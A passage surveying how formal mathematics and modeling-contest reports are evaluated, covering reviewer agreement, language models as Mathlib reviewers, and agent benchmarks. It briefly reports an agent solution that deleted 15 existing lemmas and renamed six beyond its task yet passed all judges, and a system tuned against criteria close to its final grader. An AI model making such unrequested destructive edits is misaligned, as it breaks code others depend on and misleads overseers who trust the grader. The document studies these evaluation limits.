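The clearest figures on reviewer agreement come from a study by Zhang and colleagues, in which three reviewers independently judged the faithfulness of 59 of Aristotle's formalizations. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of them. Agreement about design could well be lower, because a reviewer has to imagine future uses as well as compare two statements. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which evaluates informal proofs, calls proof quality inherently subjective, since mathematicians can disagree about elegance and readers need different amounts of detail.

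Several other studies use more than one expert but do not measure agreement between experts working independently. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), one expert marked passages and the links between them, and a second expert revised the result. The final versions overlapped with the originals by 93.5% for passages and 89.5% for links. Two experts starting from scratch would probably have agreed less, since the second expert worked from the first one's answer. In *ProofLoom* (2026), a human and GPT-5.6 Sol separately rate each Lean formalization from 1 to 7. A second human gives a rating only when those two disagree, and reads both assessments first.

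*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) has a better design for comparing formalizations. Reviewers see the textbook proof beside each Lean version without knowing which method produced it. They rate how closely each Lean proof follows the textbook's steps, then say which Lean version they prefer and how strongly. The same procedure could compare human and AI definitions of one concept, with at least two experts judging each pair independently.

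### Language models as reviewers

Mathlib has a backlog of roughly 300 proposed changes and a median wait of about two weeks, so its reviewers have little time to spare for AI-written code. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models could help. They collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which compile. Mathlib accepted 11,409 of them. The other 4,486 either needed revision first or came from proposals that Mathlib never accepted.

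The system being tested has to decide whether each version is ready to merge. In the setting with the most information, it receives the code, summaries of Mathlib's style guides, automatic warnings and the contributor's description, but not the reviewers' comments. Coding agents can also search the library as it stood at the time.

Xie and colleagues tested two agents on 500 ready and 500 unready versions. Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the ready versions but rejected only 12% of the unready ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 38% of the ready versions and 12% of the unready ones correctly. Many of its errors were late or malformed outputs, which made up 44% of its total outputs and were scored as incorrect.

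The agents also gave each version a numerical score, which was more informative than the verdicts. In random pairs of one ready and one unready version with usable scores, Codex scored the ready version higher about 61% of the time and Claude Code about 66%. So the agents could tell the groups apart to some extent, even though Codex approved nearly everything.

These results may understate what language models can do, because GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off and Claude Code had only five minutes per case. No Mathlib reviewer took the same test, so it is unclear how well a person would do without the discussion.

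A proposal's history is also an imperfect guide to its quality. Xie and colleagues examined 30 proposals that Mathlib never accepted and found a documented technical objection to 20 of them. In 15 cases, the material supplied to the systems supported the objection. But leaving out all such proposals changed the results by less than one percentage point, so they do not explain the poor performance.

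Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, reports better results on a narrower task. Each of the dataset's 218 pairs contains an early version of a declaration that reviewers sent back and the version Mathlib accepted. A language model searches the library and scores each version separately on five criteria, including how well it uses existing results and how clearly it is structured. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of pairs. The other five models did so in 63.5% to 75.2%.

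In one pair, the early proof re-proved a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted proof replaced that argument with one line. Every model marked the early version down in every run. An agent can find this kind of fault by searching Mathlib.

Rerunning a judge reversed between a fifth and nearly half of the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 also selected the pairs, choosing proposals whose two versions differed significantly. This may have favored differences it could recognize. Caldwell excluded revisions that only changed formatting or that involved a new declaration. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model can tell which definitions a library should have.

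### Following instructions and building theories

*APE-Bench* (Xin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has agents edit Mathlib rather than review it. The current version has 100 tasks from real changes made in one week of January 2026. One task is to automate the proof that the square root function is continuous and add three facts about its behavior at infinity. The edited code must compile, and at least two of three GPT-5.2 judges must agree that it follows the instructions, is mathematically correct and avoids unrelated changes.

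With a limit of $3 per task, Gemini 3 Flash completed 47% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 24%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower partly because of their price. They often made more progress per step but reached the spending limit sooner.

Xin and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with expert labels on 64 solutions. The verdicts matched the labels on 58 (90.6%). The judges wrongly accepted four solutions and wrongly rejected two. In one error, all three judges accepted a solution that correctly added the required fact but also deleted 15 existing lemmas and renamed six others, which would break code that used them. In another, two of the three rejected a correct solution because it included small, harmless improvements.

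The instructions specify which results to add, so the person who wrote the original change has already made most of the design decisions. A high score would show that an agent can carry out such decisions reliably.

Agents have more freedom in *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, such as lecture notes on number theory and probability. Experts wrote and checked the Lean statements. The agent has to prove them and can spend up to $200 per task, adding any definitions and lemmas it needs.

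GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks (82%), Claude Opus 5 solved 211, and Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest of the nine models, solved 150. GPT-6 Astra introduced new definitions in 73.3% of its solutions. Its median solution had 300 lines of code that the final proof depended on, including 20 lemmas and 3 definitions, and the most definitions in any solution was 77. Across all its solutions, 94% of such code was supporting material outside the proofs of the required statements.

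The grader checks that the agent has proved exactly the required statements without extra axioms, but it does not assess the new definitions. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted proof does not establish that the code has the quality of abstraction or the maintainability that a library like Mathlib requires.

On a smaller set of problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42 in all three of its runs. For 38 of them, it used the same main mathematical argument each time, but the Lean code could differ a lot.

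### Libraries that agents can search

Perhaps definitions matter less when the next user is an AI agent. Ilin and Nugent accept that code like theirs could be useful in a large repository where an agent searches many narrow results for the one it needs. Lean Pool, which Ilin and Asher created, collects finished projects without trying to combine them into a unified library. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, describes a related proposal called "merely true", which would send AI-generated contributions to a library separate from Mathlib. Tau Ceti, by contrast, is an experiment that aims to build one coherent library. AI systems write all of its code, but people review its plans.

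The argument for searchable repositories is strong for theorems stated in Mathlib's vocabulary, because an agent can use such a theorem as soon as it finds it, however untidy the surrounding code is. If a theorem uses a project's own version of a concept, the agent must first convert it. If ten projects each define a concept differently, someone might need to connect 45 pairs of definitions. If the projects agree on one of the ten as the standard, nine connecting theorems are enough, and choosing that standard is much of what a curated library does.

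Agents may become so good at making these connections, or at rebuilding a theory from nothing, that the extra work hardly matters. The *AutoformBench* results partly support this view, since GPT-6 Astra built most of the missing theories it needed. Building them is not yet cheap, though. The benchmark's 3,069 runs cost about $41 each on average, and every task started without the definitions built for the others.

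Arnal and colleagues propose testing next whether agents can recognize theory that several tasks share, build it once and reuse it. The same set-up could test the case for searchable repositories. Researchers would give one group of agents a cluttered collection of earlier results and another group a curated library of the same mathematics, then compare the resources each group uses on the same new theorems.

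## Judging open-ended modeling reports

Each team in a modeling contest chooses its own variables, assumptions and method, and so decides what the question means mathematically. Judges therefore can't start from a fixed mathematical statement, as a reviewer of formal mathematics can when checking how code expresses a theorem.

### A tennis match in two representations

A good example is *Momentum in Tennis* (2024), a problem from the Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM), which the Consortium for Mathematics and its Applications (COMAP) runs for undergraduates. The problem describes the 2023 Wimbledon final, in which Carlos Alcaraz beat Novak Djokovic 1–6, 7–6, 6–1, 3–6, 6–4. People often attribute such swings to momentum. Teams receive a record of every point and have to describe the flow of play and answer a coach who thinks the swings are random. The full statement, COMAP's *Problem C*,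 allows 25 pages, including a memo of one or two pages.

The statement gives no mathematical definition of momentum, so the team has to supply one. One option is a running score for Alcaraz, updated after every point:

```
new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × (result − expected result)
```

The result is 1 if Alcaraz wins the point and 0 if not. The expected result might be 0.65 when Alcaraz serves and 0.35 when Djokovic does, since the server usually wins. Winning a point on serve then adds 0.035, and winning one against the serve adds 0.065. A commentator could plot this score during a match to show who has been playing better recently, and by how much.

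The plot would not work as an answer to the coach, because the score also swings when every point is independent of the last. With these numbers, it would typically move about 0.11 above or below zero even if only the serve mattered. A viewer would see that as a player winning 11 percentage points more or less often than expected.

Another team might use just two probabilities, the server's chance of winning a point after winning the previous one and after losing it. If the two are equal, there is no momentum of this kind. Suppose servers won 65% of 200 points that followed a win and 61% of 100 points that followed a loss. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 4 could easily be luck. With 30 such matches the standard error falls to about 1, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to luck. The team would still have to allow for differences between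 players, since mixing strong and weak servers can produce the same pattern. This representation suits the coach's question, but it ignores everything before the previous point and would make a poor graph for television.

### How contest judges work

According to *MCM/ICM Judging in three rounds*, each paper submitted to COMAP's contests gets at least two readings in the first round, a second round settles the unclear cases, and a final panel picks the winners. *Frequently asked questions*, a page for prospective judges, puts a typical first reading at 10 to 15 minutes. New judges usually take 30 to 50 papers at $10 each, and some of the weaker papers get no further reading. COMAP's *2026 MCM ICM Results* (2026) reports that 5,194 teams attempted one of the problems and six of them won the top award, Outstanding.

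Judges this rushed depend heavily on the writing. COMAP warns that they are unlikely to read much past a poor summary, and it tells teams not to send programs because the judges will not use them. The judging criteria include a justification of the chosen approach, along with its assumptions, strengths and weaknesses. But these items appear in a list about the quality of writing, so a team gets credit for a good choice only if it explains the choice well.

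No one seems to have published a measurement of how often contest judges agree. In 1996, COMAP set a contest problem about judging, which asked how judges who can each read only some of the papers should pick, say, three winners from 100 so that all three are among the best six. The problem assumes a true ranking that every judge would accept.

The closest evidence concerns research reports written by AI systems. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of reports without knowing which method had produced them. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A language-model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs is a small sample, and contest papers may vary more in quality. But if contest judges agree about as often as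 these experts did, one judge's preference between two good reports is weak evidence of which is better.

### Language models in expert roles

ModelingBench, the benchmark in *ModelingAgent*, has 68 problems from contests held between 2000 and 2025 for school and university students. The system being tested can search the web, run Python and read documents before it writes its report.

An automatic grader called ModelingJudge then has GPT-4o play four experts: one in mathematical modeling, one in data analysis and two in fields related to the problem, such as environmental science for a question about forests. The experts score how well grounded the modeling, data and analysis are, and how innovative the approach is. A single language-model judge scores structure and completeness. The final score is the unweighted average of these six scores.

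The table shows results for DeepSeek-Chat, the language model with the highest final score, and for award-winning human reports.

| Report | Modeling | Innovativeness | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat alone | 59.0 | 35.9 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat with tools | 67.4 | 45.5 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat in the ModelingAgent system | 92.1 | 74.7 | 82.4 |
| Award-winning human reports | 80.3 | 70.7 | 84.6 |

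The ModelingAgent system divides the work among agents that propose ideas, find data, do the mathematics and write. A critic scores their drafts and asks for revisions. The critic and ModelingJudge both use criteria drawn from COMAP's commentaries on past contests, so the system revised its drafts against something close to the final test. This may explain part of the jump in the third row, and perhaps why GPT-4o judged its reports more innovative than those of contest winners.

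As a human check, twelve volunteers, most of them with contest experience, spent about ten minutes ranking anonymous solutions to the same problem. When the solutions came from different methods, ModelingAgent's came first 46% of the time and the award-winning human solution 42%. These percentages fit 11 and 10 votes out of 24, a difference too small to be meaningful. When the solutions came from seven language models all using the ModelingAgent system, QwQ-32B took half of the first places and DeepSeek-Chat took 4%. ModelingJudge had ranked DeepSeek-Chat first and QwQ-32B second.

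The volunteers also tried to pick out the human solution from four, and the paper reports that they mistook an AI solution for it more than half the time. Random guessing would be wrong three-quarters of the time, so this does not show that the AI solutions were indistinguishable from the human one. The paper gives no coefficient of agreement between ModelingJudge and people.

ModelingJudge scores the choice of representation under "problem framing", one of five items averaged to give the innovativeness score. Innovativeness is one-sixth of the final score, so framing counts for one-thirtieth. The item measures novelty rather than usefulness. A conventional formulation gets 0, however well it suits the problem, and a perfect mark requires a formulation that changes how people see the whole subject.

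The choice of problems further reduces the role of representation. GPT-4o rated each candidate problem on whether established methods seemed to apply, and the researchers dropped or simplified those where none did. This keeps the benchmark feasible but removes many of the problems that most needed a new representation.

### Criteria written for each problem

Scoring against a general list of qualities can reward a polished report that does not solve the problem. *How Far Are We?* therefore uses separate criteria for each of 97 problems from China's postgraduate contest. A language model splits each problem into subtasks and writes three to five criteria for each of seven stages, and experts check the output. The stages are identifying the problem, formulating it, making assumptions, constructing the mathematics, solving it, writing code and analyzing the results. The language-model judge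 must find evidence in the report for every criterion, and treats anything unstated as missing.

Three medal-winning students served as the experts for comparison. The measure of agreement was an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between reports:

```
agreement = V(reports) / (V(reports) + V(raters) + V(noise))
```

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being harsher than others, and V(noise) is the remaining variance. Agreement with the experts was 0.673 for the problem-specific criteria and 0.012 for a general list of qualities from an earlier study (not ModelingJudge's).

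The contrast is probably exaggerated. Scores from the general list were bunched between about 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, and this measure penalizes a generous rater even if it ranks the reports correctly. The experts also used the same problem-specific criteria as the automatic judge, which biases the comparison in favor of those criteria. The paper does not report how well the three experts agreed with each other.

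One radar-tracking report shows why scores from the general list were too high. It described advanced methods fluently and scored 8.5 to 9 on each general quality, but its code did not run. Under the problem-specific criteria, the code scored between 0 and 2.8 on the four subtasks.

The tested systems were DeepSeek-V3.2, o4-mini and several versions of Qwen. They did best at identifying and formulating the problem, where the paper describes them as near expert level. They scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for assumptions, construction and solving, and about 2 to 3 for code and analysis of results. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved performance in the early stages but hardly at all in the late ones. Despite the paper's title, nobody scored a human-written report, so the gap between these systems and contest winners is unknown.

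The explanations for low scores are more informative than the averages. The table covers subtasks that scored below 8 at each stage. Each range shows the lowest and highest values across four language models, and a subtask can have several faults.

| Stage | Fault | Share of low-scoring subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | essential parts missing | 46–81% |
| Construction | unclear variables or symbols | 32–61% |
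| Construction | departs from the goal of the task | 3–14% |
| Solving | unsuitable method | 1–3% |
| Code | no usable code | 58–89% |
| Code | results not reproducible | 72–76% |

The judge rarely faulted the choice of approach, but the criteria gave it little opportunity to do so because every system received the same subtasks in the same order. The experts and their language model had already decided how to break up the problem, which is one of the most important choices a contest team makes.

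The weakness in coding is probably out of date, since newer agents routinely write and run their own programs.

### Numbers instead of judges

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not use a judge. Its 18 tasks are problems A, B and C of the MCM and of China's undergraduate contest from 2023 to 2025. An agent has up to four hours to work with the official data and figures, without internet access, and returns a file of results. The grader reads only certain numbers from the file, much as optimization benchmarks read an optimal value.

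To make this possible, Wu and colleagues had to fix many things that a contest leaves open:

- which question counts (only the last one in each problem)
- which quantities to score (60 in all, between two and six per problem)
- the name and type of every field in the file
- whether a higher value, a lower value or a particular value is best
- the reference values, taken from 94 papers that won top awards (between 1 and 18 per problem)
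- the conditions that any possible answer must satisfy

An answer that violates one of the conditions scores zero. In a problem about a field of solar mirrors, for instance, the rated power must be at least 60 megawatts. Seven answers failed in this way. Wu and colleagues also restate the conditions as 624 small theorems for Lean to check. This one confirms that 0.72, written in thousandths, is a possible probability:

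```lean
example : 0 ≤ 720 ∧ 720 ≤ 1000 := by decide
```

The theorems check that values are within range and that fields are consistent with each other. They cannot show that the mirrors would produce 60 megawatts, because the file contains only the agent's own figure for the power.

The grader scores each passing answer on how close it comes to each award-winning paper, then averages the scores. When a result is better the higher or lower it is, beating the paper's value counts as matching it. GPT-6 Astra averaged 64.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 63.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 59.8% at about a hundredth of the cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.9% on the Chinese problems, which usually have well-defined final numbers, and 46.2% on the more open-ended MCM problems.

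Wu and colleagues include no comparison with human judges and no human baseline. They could obtain a baseline by scoring each award-winning paper against the others, which would show how much of the missing 35% reflects disagreement among good teams.

Ten of the 11 Outstanding papers on the tennis problem conclude that momentum is real, and the other concludes that it is not. An answer that agrees with the ten scores 90.9%, and one that agrees with the eleventh scores 9.1%. The eleventh paper would itself score 9.1%, all of it from agreeing with itself, although COMAP's judges ranked it among the best in the contest. GPT-6 Astra averaged 36.4% over three runs, which is what one run that agreed with the majority and two that didn't would produce. Wu and colleagues say they exclude this problem from headline rankings because the score depends on which valid statistical test the agent chose,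 but their printed average of 64.6% includes it.

Other low scores come from vague fields. COMAP's *Problem B* (2025) asks how Juneau, Alaska, a city of about 30,000 people, should manage tourism after 1.6 million cruise passengers visited in a year. One scored field is a "sustainability score" with no fixed scale. The reference value is 1.007, GPT-5.5 gave 0.900, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave 79.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The two models also recommended quite different daily limits, 20,000 and 14,000 visitors. That difference would matter a great deal to the city, but both models averaged 42.9% on the problem.

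When a problem has one right answer, checking the number can expose a bad representation. In one Chinese problem, a "dragon" made of linked benches follows a curved path, and the task is to find the fastest head speed that keeps every handle at or below 2 meters per second. The award-winning reference paper gave 1.406 because it calculated positions only at whole seconds and missed the worst moment, at 14.48 seconds, when one handle moves 1.605 times as fast as the head. The correct limit is 2/1.605, or about 1.246. Before Wu and colleagues found the error, 12 systems with the correct value scored 49.8%, while two that repeated the paper's mistake scored 100%.

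The consistency check alone would not have caught this error. It requires the head speed times the reported speed ratio to equal 2, and the paper's ratio of 1.422 satisfies that. Finding the error required a calculation with finer time resolution.

### Whether any score isolates the representation

One way to test a grading method is to imagine changing one feature of a report at a time. Suppose two reports on the tennis problem are equally well written and have no calculation errors, but one uses the running score and the other uses the two probabilities. A method that isolates the choice of representation should give them different grades, and neither grade should change if someone rewrites the report in better prose.

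None of the three methods passes. ModelingJudge might give the less familiar report a higher mark for framing, but that mark is a small part of the total and depends on how the report presents its novelty. The Terminal-style benchmark has the advantage of ignoring prose, but it scores only the final numbers, so two representations that produce the same numbers get the same score, even if one could answer many more questions.

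The stage-by-stage criteria come closest, because formulation and construction are marked separately and good prose elsewhere cannot make up for a low mark in either. But missing parts and unclear symbols account for most of the low construction marks, so these marks largely measure how completely the report is written. The criteria also favor the approach assumed when they were written. The language model that writes them has to classify each subtask as prediction, optimization, simulation, another listed type or a combination of these before it sees any report. In the earlier ambulance question, criteria written for an optimization problem could penalize a team that simulated emergencies. The criteria for the radar problem include converting distances and angles into a local grid of east, north and up, so a report that tracked its targets directly in distances and angles would lose marks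 however accurate its predictions were.

A good but unusual representation would therefore score badly under these criteria unless their writer had anticipated it. For example, one report on predicting the properties of molecules replaced fixed cutoffs and a specified sequence of statistical methods with alternatives that the paper calls individually reasonable. It scored 8.5 for rigor on the general list, but 0.5 out of 10 for construction on one subtask. According to the paper, the problem had prescribed the original methods, so some penalty was fair. It is harder to judge whether a penalty is fair when the problem leaves the method open and the prescription comes only from the person or program that wrote the criteria.

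ModelingJudge can give unusual work more credit than the Terminal-style benchmark does, within limits. Its instructions cap the innovativeness score at 0.25 out of 1 if a report uses only standard methods or doesn't properly validate its innovation. A new representation could score well if the report tests it thoroughly. In the Terminal-style benchmark, it would score well only if its results were close to those of earlier winners or beat them in the expected direction. A better definition of momentum that revealed no effect would score 9.1% there.

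Human judges have been more flexible. COMAP's judges gave the same top award to tennis papers with opposite conclusions, so they were not grading the conclusion alone. Judges of a school contest also noticed what a representation made possible. In IM2C's *Judges’ Commentary* (2015), on a problem about scheduling the filming of a movie, they wrote that most teams' formulations were hard to optimize and that one option was to revise the formulation until an optimum could be found. The MCM also has a prize for an especially creative paper, but according to COMAP's *The Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM)*, it goes to one of the finalists, so an unusual paper must first impress two readers who may each spend a quarter of an hour on it.

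All of these judges and programs grade a report on questions its authors already knew about. A further test could ask new questions after the reports are finished. For the tennis problem, these might be whether a player who has just lost a long rally should change tactics, or who had the upper hand in the third set. The same language model would answer them for each report, using only that report's variables and assumptions, with the same data and budget each time. The quality of the prose would matter much less, and a representation that looked odd to the first judges could score well by answering more of the questions.
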